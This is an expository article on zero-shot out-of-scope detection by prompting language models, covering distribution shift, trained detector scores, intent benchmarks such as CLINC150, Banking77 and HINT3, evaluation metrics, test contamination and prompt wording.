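# Asking a language model whether an input falls outside the known labels: zero-shot out-of-distribution detection by prompting

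## What it means to fall outside a label set, and how trained detectors flag it

Out-of-scope detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's *label set*, its list of known classes. An input is *in scope* if its true class is on the list and *out of scope* otherwise. Papers also use the terms in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD), in-domain and out-of-domain, or known and unknown. For years, the usual detector was a model trained on examples of the known classes. A newer approach skips this training and instead prompts a general-purpose language model with the labels and the input, asking whether any of the labels fits.

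A bank's chat assistant has a label set of *intents*, the things a customer may want done, such as checking a balance or reporting fraud. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", no intent fits, but an ordinary classifier has to return something from its list, so the customer may get an account balance in reply. The query comes from a dataset that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) present in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They illustrate the problem with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an out-of-scope query for a known one and gives an unrelated answer. They argue that such queries are unavoidable because most users do not know exactly what a system supports. They consider a missed out-of-scope query worse than a false alarm, because a miss produces a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only triggers a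 fallback message asking the customer to try again. That ranking suits a chatbot, but it would look different at a bank where a human agent has to handle every rejection.

### The task

Write $S=\{l_1,\dots,l_N\}$ for the label set and $x$ for the input. A detector is a function $D$ with

$$D(x)\in S\cup\{\text{unknown}\}.$$

*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) sets up intent detection in this form. The answer "unknown" is the *reject option*. The function decides whether any label fits and, if so, which one. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds that detection should not harm the classification of in-scope inputs, which rules out rejecting nearly everything. Other authors study the same task under other names. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) applies it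 to authorship and news topics as well as intents.

Whether an input is out of scope depends on both the input and $S$. If the bank removes "transfer" from its list, every transfer request becomes out of scope. A detector that is right about a message for one bank can therefore be wrong about the same message for a bank with different services.

### New classes, new frequencies and new forms

"Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on. A reject option is normally the right response to only one of them. In the table, $p(y)$ is the frequency of each class, $p(x\mid y)$ is what inputs of a given class look like, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the correct class for a given input.

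| Change | What moves | What holds still | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | Some inputs have a true class outside $S$ | The meaning of the known labels | Customers start asking about crypto wallets, which no intent covers |
| Class frequencies | $p(y)$ over the known classes | $p(x\mid y)$ | Fraud reports rise from 1 message in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the form of the inputs | $p(y\mid x)$ | Customers start dictating, and messages arrive full of transcription errors |

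Two communities use the term *label shift* for different things. In statistics it means a change in how often each label occurs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If the disease has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray, there is no reason to answer "unknown". The clinic needs to estimate the new frequencies so that it can correct the classifier for them.

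The estimate rests on one equation. Let $\hat y$ be the classifier's output, $p$ the old data and $q$ the new. Then

$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_{j} p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j).$$

We get the left side by counting outputs on new, unlabelled data and the conditional probabilities from old, labelled data. This leaves linear equations for the new class frequencies $q(y)$. Suppose the bank's classifier labels 90% of true fraud reports as fraud, along with 2% of everything else, and this week it labels 11% of all messages as fraud. The true share $q$ then satisfies $0.11=0.9q+0.02(1-q)$, so about 10% of messages are fraud reports.

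If the questions about crypto wallets now arrive and the classifier files some of them under fraud, the estimate will count those as fraud reports. The sum needs another term for the new class, and the old data can't supply it. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives COVID-19 as a case where the assumption fails, and defines a combined problem in which known classes change frequency and a new class may also appear. Its method works on a whole batch of unlabelled new data, but the assistant has to judge each message as it comes, and nobody can tell from one message that frequencies have changed.

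Much of the detection literature uses "label shift" to mean the arrival of inputs from new classes, those outside $S$. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift", and *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) creates label shifts by withholding whole classes. This is the meaning that matters for a reject option.

A detector usually should not flag covariate shift, where the form of an input changes but its label does not. A misspelt request for a balance is still a request for a balance, so flagging it is a false alarm. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and the appearance of new classes as independent axes, with examples from driving. A camera system that has never been trained on bicycles needs to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept. At night, the system processes familiar categories under conditions that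 may degrade its performance. When both changes happen at once, Yang and colleagues want the model to detect the new class while staying robust to the change in form. They allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may reasonably refuse any input that departs from its training data.

The definition of a label can also change, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls concept shift. If the bank decides that "card not working" now includes virtual cards, more messages are in scope even though the list of label names stays the same.

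### Near and far

Out-of-scope inputs differ in how closely they resemble a known class. For a banking system, a request for an online TV show is far out of scope, while a request for a banking service that the system does not support is near out of scope (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021, *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*).

To measure the difference, they took 15 banking intents and withheld five that resembled some of the remaining ten. For example, they withheld "bill due" but kept "bill balance". They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on five examples of each remaining intent. It flagged 97.0% of the far queries and 78.4% of the near ones, with the same accuracy on in-scope queries in both tests. The near queries were harder to flag because the classifier's confidence on them overlapped with its confidence on in-scope queries, so no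 threshold could separate the two cleanly.

"Near" and "far" have more than one definition, and an input can be near under one and far under another. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) measures distance from the training data in a model's feature space. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts an input as near if only its class is new, and as far if its style has obviously changed too. Under that rule, the query "how are my sports teams doing" would be near, because it has the same style as a banking request. Judged by topic, it is far. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 out-of-scope queries from the same dataset, only four had anything to do with banking. Results on "near" inputs are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. For a language model that reads label names, similarity in meaning to a known class is the more useful measure,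 because that similarity makes the model more likely to choose a wrong label.

The division into two groups is a simplification. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces it with levels of semantic distance from the known classes. The bank's customers would ask questions at every level, from "when is my bill due" through a question about mortgage law to one about football scores.

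### Outside the labels, inside the training text

For a small classifier, "out of distribution" fairly clearly meant unlike the data it was trained on. The phrase is ambiguous for a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text before anyone gives it a task. The sports query is ordinary English, and the model's pretraining text will have included countless sentences like it, so the query is not unusual by that standard.

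Detection by label set uses a different standard. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an input as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes in the task at hand, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. The paper concerns images, but the definition applies unchanged to text. The model's broad knowledge is then an advantage, because recognising that a message is about sport gives good reason to conclude that no banking label fits.

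Some papers still judge whether data is out of distribution by comparing it with the pretraining data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, supports its claim to be out of distribution by estimating how much its material overlaps with the models' training corpora. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes how hard it is to define truly out-of-distribution data for such heavily pretrained models, so it trains a small model from scratch on simple stories with no typos and then feeds it typos. These experiments test whether a model copes with unfamiliar material. Their results, good or bad, do not show whether a model will notice that a familiar request is missing from a list of labels.

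### How trained detectors decide

Most trained detectors for text work in two stages. First, an encoder, typically a pretrained model of modest size such as BERT, turns the input into a vector $z=f(x)$. Further training on labelled in-scope examples arranges these vectors so that each class forms its own cluster. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) describes one popular training objective, which draws examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart by a margin, making inputs from unknown classes easier to detect. The second stage computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in the score they use.

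The oldest and simplest is the *maximum softmax probability*. The classifier's last layer gives each label $c$ a number $g_c(x)$, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{g_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{g_j(x)}},\qquad D(x)=\text{unknown if }\max_c p(c\mid x)<\delta.$$

The detector rejects an input when even the most probable label gets a low probability. This can fail because the probabilities of the known labels must add up to one, even for an input that fits none of them, so one label can still get most of the probability. Zhang and colleagues took queries from the withheld "bill due" intent and masked the five words that these most often shared with "bill balance". One query had little left beyond "what day" and "my water", but RoBERTa still assigned it to "bill balance" with probability 0.84.

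The *energy score* uses the same logits without that normalisation:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{g_j(x)}.$$

When all the logits are low, the energy is high and the detector rejects the input. Consider three labels and two inputs, one with logits (2, 0, 0) and the other with (12, 10, 10). Softmax gives the top label a probability of 0.79 in both cases because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are about −2.2 and −12.2, so the first input would be much more suspicious under the energy score.

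Other detectors ignore the logits and look at where $z$ lies. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training vectors around their class averages. The formula gives the squared distance to the nearest class centre, scaled by how widely examples normally spread in each direction. A departure along a direction in which customers' wording varies a lot counts for little. The baseline in Erlygin and Zaytsev drops the scaling and rejects an input whose cosine similarity to the nearest class centre is too low.

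A class centre is a poor summary of an intent that people express in several unrelated ways. The *nearest-neighbour distance* avoids centres altogether:

$$d_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example. An input is suspicious if even its closest relatives in the training data are far away. The price is that the system has to store the training vectors and search them for every message.

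With *learned class boundaries*, each class gets a radius $\Delta_c$ of its own, which training adjusts to the spread of its examples. If $c$ is the class with the nearest centre, then

$$D(x)=\text{unknown if }\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert>\Delta_c.$$

An input counts as known only if it falls inside the ball around its nearest class. Fraud reports vary widely, so their ball can be large, while the ball for routing number requests can be small. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) lists several detectors with boundaries of this general kind. Researchers are still developing the idea, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (July 2026).

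All the rules so far can work without a single out-of-scope example. A classifier with an *extra "unknown" class* cannot. It learns $N+1$ labels and picks the most probable:

$$D(x)=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,S\cup\{\text{unknown}\}}p(c\mid x).$$

Rejection becomes one more class to learn, and someone has to provide examples of it. Larson and colleagues collected real ones and describe the work as painstaking, since a person with expert knowledge of all 150 intents had to make sure that no query belonged to any of them. Rashwan and colleagues manufacture theirs. They take the vectors $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two examples from different intents and mix them,

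$$h=\theta h_a+(1-\theta)h_b,\qquad \theta\sim U(0,1),$$

which yields points in the gaps between known classes. To these they add questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, as samples of unrelated text. (Their final rule still applies a threshold to the probabilities of the known intents.) The danger is that such a classifier learns the unknowns it was shown and little else. According to Yang and colleagues, performance can depend heavily on how well the training outliers match the real ones.

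The *likelihood ratio* needs no class labels. A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare that probability under a base model and under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text:

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

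Fine-tuning makes in-scope text more probable, so a text that has gained little or nothing from it gets a high ratio and counts as out of scope. The base model represents human language in general, and comparing against it greatly improves detection. In a test with newsgroup posts as the in-scope data and sentences from film reviews as the out-of-scope data, the plain likelihood from Llama 2 7B (2023) reached an AUROC of 0.008. AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-scope input scores as more suspicious than a random in-scope one, so the plain likelihood ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. This is likely because every extra word lowers a text's probability, and newsgroup posts are much longer than review sentences. The ratio cancels most of that effect and reached 1.000. However, it only separates the in-scope domain as a whole from other text, so a separate classifier still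 has to choose the label.

### What changes with a prompt

All of these detectors learn the boundary from in-scope data, and most need more of it to set the threshold. A *zero-shot* prompt removes both steps, because the model gets only label names or descriptions, with no examples and no training on the task. Wang and colleagues, for example, give ChatGPT the names of the supported intents and tell it to return the matching one or "unknown". The method came to text rather late. Ming and colleagues built an image detector in 2022 that needs only class names for a new task, but *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) still reported that OOD research had not widely adopted direct prompting.

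With prompting, the boundary depends on the label names and how the model interprets them. In the earlier example of "bill balance" and "bill due", a detector trained on dozens of customer messages asking for a bill balance can learn from them whether questions about due dates belong under that label. The prompted model is given only the label's two-word name. If the bank's developers meant the label to cover due dates but the prompt doesn't include this, answering "unknown" would be a reasonable interpretation of the name, though wrong by the bank's definition. Wang and colleagues suspect that a similar mismatch causes some of ChatGPT's confusion between intents.

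In exchange, prompting makes the label set easy to change. Adding an intent takes one more line in the prompt, whereas a trained detector needs new examples and usually another round of training. The prompted detector can be built without customer messages, so Wang and colleagues recommend it where privacy matters. They also point out that the model can name the intent of a message it rejects, which the trained detectors in their comparison cannot do. The bank could use a week of these named intents as a rough list of services to consider next.

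The two approaches overlap somewhat. Rashwan and colleagues describe one trained detector, SCOOS, that uses the meaning of class names to tighten its boundaries, and its success depends on the quality of those names. A prompt can also include a few labelled examples for each intent, which makes it *few-shot* and gives the model some of the information that the names leave out.

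## Setting up a test and reading the metrics

Testing a detector requires messages with known answers, including some whose correct answer is "unknown". The in-scope messages can come from any labelled dataset. To get out-of-scope messages, researchers either remove some classes from the label set, so that messages from those classes no longer fit, or collect messages that never fitted any label.

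### Withholding classes

*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, a collection of 13,083 customer service queries labelled with 77 banking intents. It contains no out-of-scope queries, so researchers create them by keeping a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as the label set and withholding the rest. Queries from the withheld intents stay in the test, with "unknown" as the correct answer. At 25%, the label set has 19 intents and the other 58 are out of scope. Researchers leave the withheld intents out of a trained detector's training examples and a prompted model's list of labels.

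Results depend on which intents the draw withholds, so experimenters usually repeat the draw. Wang, He and colleagues average three runs per setting, and Rashwan and colleagues use ten random seeds. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues drew 27 of the 77 intents once and named the result BANKING77-OOS, which gives later work a fixed split to reuse. Another variant introduces the withheld classes gradually. *MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) starts with four known topics in each of 12 languages and adds new ones over three successive tests, until there are 10 to 14. This is closer to real use, where new subjects appear over time.

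Scores with 25% and 75% of intents known are hard to compare because two things change at once. On Banking77, the label list grows from 19 intents to 58, while the out-of-scope share of the test falls from about 75% to 25%. Some papers also add queries from other sources. Rashwan and colleagues add the same 1,200 out-of-scope queries from another dataset, CLINC150, to every test. With 25% of Banking77 intents known, their test has 760 in-scope queries, 2,320 from withheld banking intents and the 1,200 from CLINC150, so 82% of it is out of scope. About a third of the out-of-scope queries come from CLINC150, and hardly any of those concern banking, so a detector can get much of its score by rejecting questions on unrelated topics such as sport.

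### The choice of classes sets the difficulty

A random draw may remove an intent and leave the most similar one in the label set, or remove both. Wang, Qiu and colleagues control for this in *Text Meets Topology*, a benchmark of documents linked by citations, purchases or replies. They withhold classes in three ways. One is a random draw, and in the other two a language model chooses the classes from their names and any descriptions. In the similar split, each withheld class resembles one that stays, as with machine learning and theory. In the dissimilar split, the withheld classes are as different as possible from those that stay, as with music and machine learning.

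On Cora, a network of computer science papers in seven categories, they withheld three categories at a time. The maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.848 on the random split, and 0.868 and 0.784 on the two deliberately chosen splits. The paper's results table labels the harder of these two "similar", but its list of withheld classes labels the same three categories "dissimilar". The table's label is more plausible, since it agrees with the experiment by Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues in which RoBERTa missed far more of the queries that resembled a known intent. Either way, the choice of categories moved the score of one method on one dataset by about eight points, which is as large as many of the differences papers report between methods.

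### Collecting requests that fit no label

Larson and colleagues' CLINC150 dataset covers 150 intents in 10 domains such as banking, travel and cooking. Crowd workers wrote its 23,700 queries. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, which gives 4,500 in-scope test queries. The remaining 1,200 queries are out of scope, and 1,000 of them are for testing.

Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who had been asked for a query with a certain intent but wrote one that matched none of the 150. The rest came from prompts meant to elicit out-of-scope queries, on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries from any one prompt. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, and the others matched one of the 150 intents.

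Larson and colleagues argue that their method makes a better test than withholding classes, because withheld classes form a few coherent groups that differ substantially from the known ones. They describe their own queries as varied and often similar in topic to in-scope queries. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues object that most of these queries are unrelated to the domain a system serves, so they withhold intents from the same domain instead. Both descriptions can be correct because they apply to different label sets. "Create a contact labeled mom" is close to the text-message intent of an assistant with all 150 intents, but far from anything a bank offers.

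Neither dataset has one agreed version. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier papers on clustering with language models discarded CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* re-splits both datasets into 60% training, 10% validation and 30% test data, so its scores are not comparable with those on the original splits. Larson and colleagues kept all in-scope queries by one worker in the same part of the data, because a worker's phrasings resemble each other. If a new split scatters these queries, a trained detector will be tested on near-copies of its training examples, an advantage that a zero-shot prompt doesn't have.

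*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) took its test queries from three live chatbots in India, one selling mattresses, one selling fitness supplements and one supporting online gaming. The queries are the first messages users sent over 15 days, including their slang and spelling mistakes. Between 42% and 72% were out of scope. Some of these concerned the business but matched no defined intent, such as "Covid19 how can you deliver", which all four commercial and open-source platforms in the study classified as a request to check a postcode.

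| Dataset | Known intents | In-scope test items | Out-of-scope test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 in 10 domains | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Banking77 | 77 in one domain | 3,080 | None until someone withholds intents |
| HINT3: SOFMattress | 21 | 231 | 166 |
| HINT3: Curekart | 28 | 452 | 539 |
| HINT3: Powerplay11 | 59 | 275 | 708 |

(The statistics table in Wang, He and colleagues has the columns for CLINC150 and Banking77 swapped.)

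HINT3's annotators marked every query in a non-Latin script, or in a mixture of languages, as out of scope. A request for a discount written in Hindi script therefore counts as unknown, even though its intent is on the list. This rule made sense for platforms trained only on English queries, but a multilingual language model that recognises the request and returns the matching label is marked wrong.

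Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, reject CLINC150 and Banking77 as tests of real-world performance because the queries do not come from deployed systems and each query has only one correct label. They use HINT3 and three private datasets from online shopping, in which 10% to 27% of queries are out of scope. They built these splits for their experiments, so the out-of-scope shares may not match live traffic.

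### The metrics on a small example

In this invented example, the bank tests a detector on 100 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope messages, and the detector gives each message a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

| Suspicion score | In-scope messages | Out-of-scope messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 72 | 5 |

The bank decides to flag every message with a score of 3 or more. The detector then flags 90 out-of-scope messages and 8 in-scope ones.

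- *Recall* is the share of out-of-scope messages that the detector flags: 90/100 = 90%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of in-scope messages that it flags: 8/100 = 8%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are out of scope: 90/98 = 92%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, which is low if either of them is low: $2PR/(P+R)=0.91$.

Recall alone means little, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Papers on intents usually report it with in-scope accuracy, the share of in-scope messages that get their correct label. Unlike the false alarm rate, in-scope accuracy also reflects errors where the system accepts a message but gives it the wrong label. An in-scope accuracy of 85% could mean that the system wrongly rejects 15% of in-scope messages, or that it rejects none and mislabels 15% of them.

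The other two metrics don't require a threshold chosen in advance. AUROC is calculated by pairing every out-of-scope message with every in-scope one, which gives 10,000 pairs here. The out-of-scope message has the higher score in 9,080 pairs, and another 660 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (9,080 + 330)/10,000, or about 0.94.

*FPR95* is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of out-of-scope messages. To catch that many, the bank would have to flag every message with a score of 2 or more, including 28 in-scope messages, so FPR95 is 28%. Some papers, including *Text Meets Topology*, instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-scope inputs, and report the share of out-of-scope inputs it also accepts. Under that definition, the bank would flag only scores of 4 and 5 and miss 20 out-of-scope messages, so the same detector has an FPR95 of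 20%.

A model that answers only with a label or "unknown" gives no score for ranking inputs, so it has one recall and one false alarm rate, and no AUROC or FPR95 in the usual sense. To compare it with a trained detector, Wang, Qiu and colleagues adjust the detector's threshold until the two match on one error rate, then compare the other error rate.

Averages over classes can hide a failure to reject. *Macro F1* averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, however many messages each class has. With 58 known intents, "unknown" is one class out of 59. At that setting on Banking77, Wang, He and colleagues reported an F1 of 22% for "unknown" with ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model), but an overall macro F1 of 57%, less than a point below the average for the known intents alone.

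### When out-of-scope messages are rare

The invented detector looks good on a balanced test. To see how it would do in use, let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are out of scope, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate. Out of $N$ messages, $\pi N$ are out of scope and the detector correctly flags $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are in scope, and it wrongly flags $f(1-\pi)N$. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

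$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

If the bank receives 10,000 messages and 1 in 100 is out of scope, a detector with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100 out-of-scope messages. With a false alarm rate of 8%, it also wrongly flags 792 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 882 flags are correct, or about 10%. The next table applies the same recall and false alarm rate to the mixtures in several tests.

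| Mixture of messages | Out-of-scope share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77, 25% known, with CLINC150 queries added | 82% | 98% |
| Powerplay11 | 72% | 97% |
| Balanced test | 50% | 92% |
| CLINC150, full test | 18% | 71% |
| ADP, one of the private shopping datasets | 10% | 56% |
| The bank, with 1 message in 100 out of scope | 1% | 10% |

Most flags are false alarms when $\pi<f/(r+f)$, which for this detector is an out-of-scope share below about 8%. At a share of 1%, the bank would need a false alarm rate below about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct. A test with 100 in-scope messages is too small to measure a rate that low, because it would produce about one false alarm on average, while the full Banking77 test would produce about 28.

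Recall and the false alarm rate may differ between the test and live traffic, although the calculation assumes they are the same. CLINC150 has 30 test queries for every intent, whereas a bank's customers may ask about their balance far more often than anything else. If the detector tends to reject balance requests, its false alarm rate will be higher in use than in the test.

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the out-of-scope share. When that share drops from the balanced test's level to the bank's 1%, F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.18 but AUROC stays at 0.94. *Text Meets Topology* cautions that AUROC may be less reliable when the groups differ in size, and also reports *AUPR*, the area under the curve of precision against recall. AUPR does depend on the share of positives in the test, which is roughly what a random ranking scores, so readers need to know that share to judge whether an AUPR is good.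 On one network of computer products, for example, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUPR of 0.87 despite an average AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance.

For the withheld-class protocol, the same arithmetic gives ChatGPT's precision and false alarm rate on Banking77 from the recall and F1 that Wang, He and colleagues report. The false alarm rate stays between roughly 8% and 10% at all three settings, but precision drops from about 94% with 25% of intents known to 37% with 75% known. Recall also drops, which explains part of this, but the smaller share of out-of-distribution inputs alone would have cut precision to about 60%.

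### Test items the model may have seen

CLINC150 and Banking77 have been on GitHub, with their labels, since 2019 and 2020 respectively. A language model's pretraining text may therefore include the test queries and their answers, a problem known as contamination. The evidence for it here is circumstantial, because public availability makes exposure possible but does not show that a given model memorised anything.

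Memorisation could raise recall in both kinds of test. The CLINC150 files mark "how are my sports teams doing" as out of scope, so a model that has memorised the entry can reject the query without comparing it to the known labels. With withheld classes, a model may have memorised a query's original label and reject the query because that label is missing from the list. Drawing a new random split doesn't help, because the queries are the same. A simple check is to ask the model to name the intent of each query it rejects. If it repeatedly returns the exact wording of withheld labels such as "balance not updated after bank transfer", it has probably seen the dataset.

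Arora, Jain and Merugu replace each intent name with "Label" and a random number to stop models from exploiting patterns in the names, especially on public datasets. This makes a remembered label less useful, though the query is still recognisable. It also removes the names that a zero-shot prompt depends on, so the prompt has to describe each intent instead. Private data is a stronger safeguard, but a lower score on it is weak evidence of contamination because datasets differ so much in difficulty. Across the three private datasets, the out-of-scope recall of Claude 3 Haiku (2024) ranged from 4% to 96%.

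### Withheld messages that fit a remaining label

Withholding a class assumes that its messages fit no other class. Casanueva and colleagues say that some Banking77 intents partially overlap, and give "reverted top-up" and "failed top-up" as an example. The classifier in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) returns every label it scores as plausible. For "How long will the transfer take?" it returned "transfer timing", "pending transfer" and "balance not updated after bank transfer". If a random draw withholds "transfer timing", the test requires the answer "unknown". If the model chooses "pending transfer", that counts as a miss, though a customer might be happy with the result.

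Plain labelling errors add to the problem. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, applied two automated methods to the 10,003 training queries and found that over 1,400 (14%) may be mislabelled. That figure could be too high. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check the errors their algorithm had flagged in ten other datasets, and only 51% were real. They still estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% in those test sets. The Banking77 figure covers only training data, so the test set's error rate could differ. Researchers still use the original labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), for example, acknowledges the criticism but keeps them so that its results remain comparable with earlier ones.

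Labels for real user queries are no more reliable. Annotators of the three HINT3 test sets agreed on only 73% to 80% of queries, even after the researchers had merged conflicting intents in the training data. One major reason was that the criteria for an intent were unclear, so a broad intent could overlap with a narrow one. Domain experts settled the disagreements, but a prediction that matches the overruled annotator's label is not obviously wrong.

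These ambiguous items limit recall. If 10% of the withheld messages fit a remaining label, a model that sensibly assigns them to it cannot have a recall above 90%. This probably lowers the score of a zero-shot model more than that of a trained detector, because the zero-shot model has only the label names to go by. A researcher can estimate the effect by asking people which messages in a sample of the withheld ones fit none of the remaining labels. Recall on those messages is a fairer measure of whether the model can reject inputs that fit no label.

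## Writing the prompt: the reject option, the wording and what the model is told

A zero-shot prompt has to supply what a trained detector learns from examples: the label set, permission to answer that nothing fits, and some idea of how close a fit has to be. Most published prompts for this task cover the first two, but many leave out the third. This can have a large effect. On one dataset, changing the prompt raised the share of inputs a model rejected from zero to 47%.

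### The standard template

The zero-shot prompt that Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT has five working parts. Adapted to the bank, they look like this:

| Part | Wording for the bank | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Detect whether the customer's intent is one the system supports | Makes rejection part of the task, where "classify this message" would ask only for the best label |
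| Label list | The supported intents include: check balance, report fraud, transfer | Defines the label set $S$ |
| Reject option | If it is supported, return its label, otherwise return "unknown" | Gives the model a permitted answer for messages outside $S$ |
| Answer format | Respond with "Intent:" and the label, or "Intent: unknown" | Lets a program read the answer |
| Input | Tell me the intent of this text, followed by the message | Supplies the message to judge |

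The reject option can also be an entry in the label list. In *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification*, Parikh, Tumbade and colleagues (2023) tell the model to choose exactly one intent from a list that ends with "none_of_the_above", which has its own description. With all intents in the prompt, GPT-3 (2020) flagged 67% of out-of-scope requests on each of two private business datasets. That figure includes some unusable answers, because Parikh and colleagues count any reply that contains no intent name as a rejection. Models can ignore the requested answer format, so every system needs a rule for handling replies that don't follow it.

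A prompt may need more than these five parts when the message comes from a conversation. The prompt in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) defines an out-of-scope label and also includes the preceding utterances. Without those utterances, a model could not tell whether "and the other one?" is a banking request.

Some intent studies leave out the reject option. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models with prompts that list the valid labels and ask for one of them. The results help a developer choose a model for in-scope messages, but a model with high accuracy on this test could still give a valid label to every out-of-scope message.

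### Models that rarely answer "none"

*Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares a short and a long prompt on 200 papers from Cora, a network of computer science papers, and 200 from PubMed, a network of medical papers. The short prompt lists the categories and tells the model to say "none" if none fits. The long one adds an explicit definition of out-of-distribution and asks for a brief explanation and a confidence score. It also tells the model to assume that a paper is out of scope when unsure whether it significantly aligns with a category.

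They report an AUROC and the share of papers that each model rejected. Together these give the recall $r$ and the false alarm rate $f$. A detector that only accepts or rejects ranks a pair correctly if it flags only the out-of-scope paper, and the pair is a tie if it treats both alike, so

$$\text{AUROC}=r(1-f)+\tfrac12\big[rf+(1-r)(1-f)\big]=\tfrac12(1+r-f).$$

If $\pi$ is the out-of-scope share of the sample, the share of rejected papers is $\pi r+(1-\pi)f$. For GPT-4o mini with the long prompt on PubMed, the AUROC of 0.852 means $r-f=0.705$. The model rejected 36.5% of the papers, and 42% were out of scope, so $0.42r+0.58f=0.365$. Together, these equations give $r=0.77$ and $f=0.07$. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other models, with the short prompt before each arrow and the long prompt after it.

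| Model | Cora: recall | Cora: false alarms | PubMed: recall | PubMed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% → 25% | 1% → 7% | 0% → 6% | 0% → 1% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 75% → 72% | 32% → 25% | 1% → 77% | 0% → 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 34% → 87% | 10% → 49% | 0% → 98% | 0% → 10% |

With the short prompt on PubMed, the three models rejected only one paper in 600 answers, although 84 of the 200 papers were out of scope. The long prompt made DeepSeek-V3 a good detector on PubMed, but on Cora it made the model reject about half of the in-scope papers. The long prompt changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of either effect comes from the rule about uncertainty.

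Other prompts instead favor accepting the input when the model is uncertain. In *AD-LLM*, a benchmark for detecting anomalous text, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) tell the model to treat an uncertain case as normal. In *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) choose the instruction according to the label set. If the known classes cover only a small part of their field, they expect the model to reject too readily, so they tell it to reject only when highly confident.

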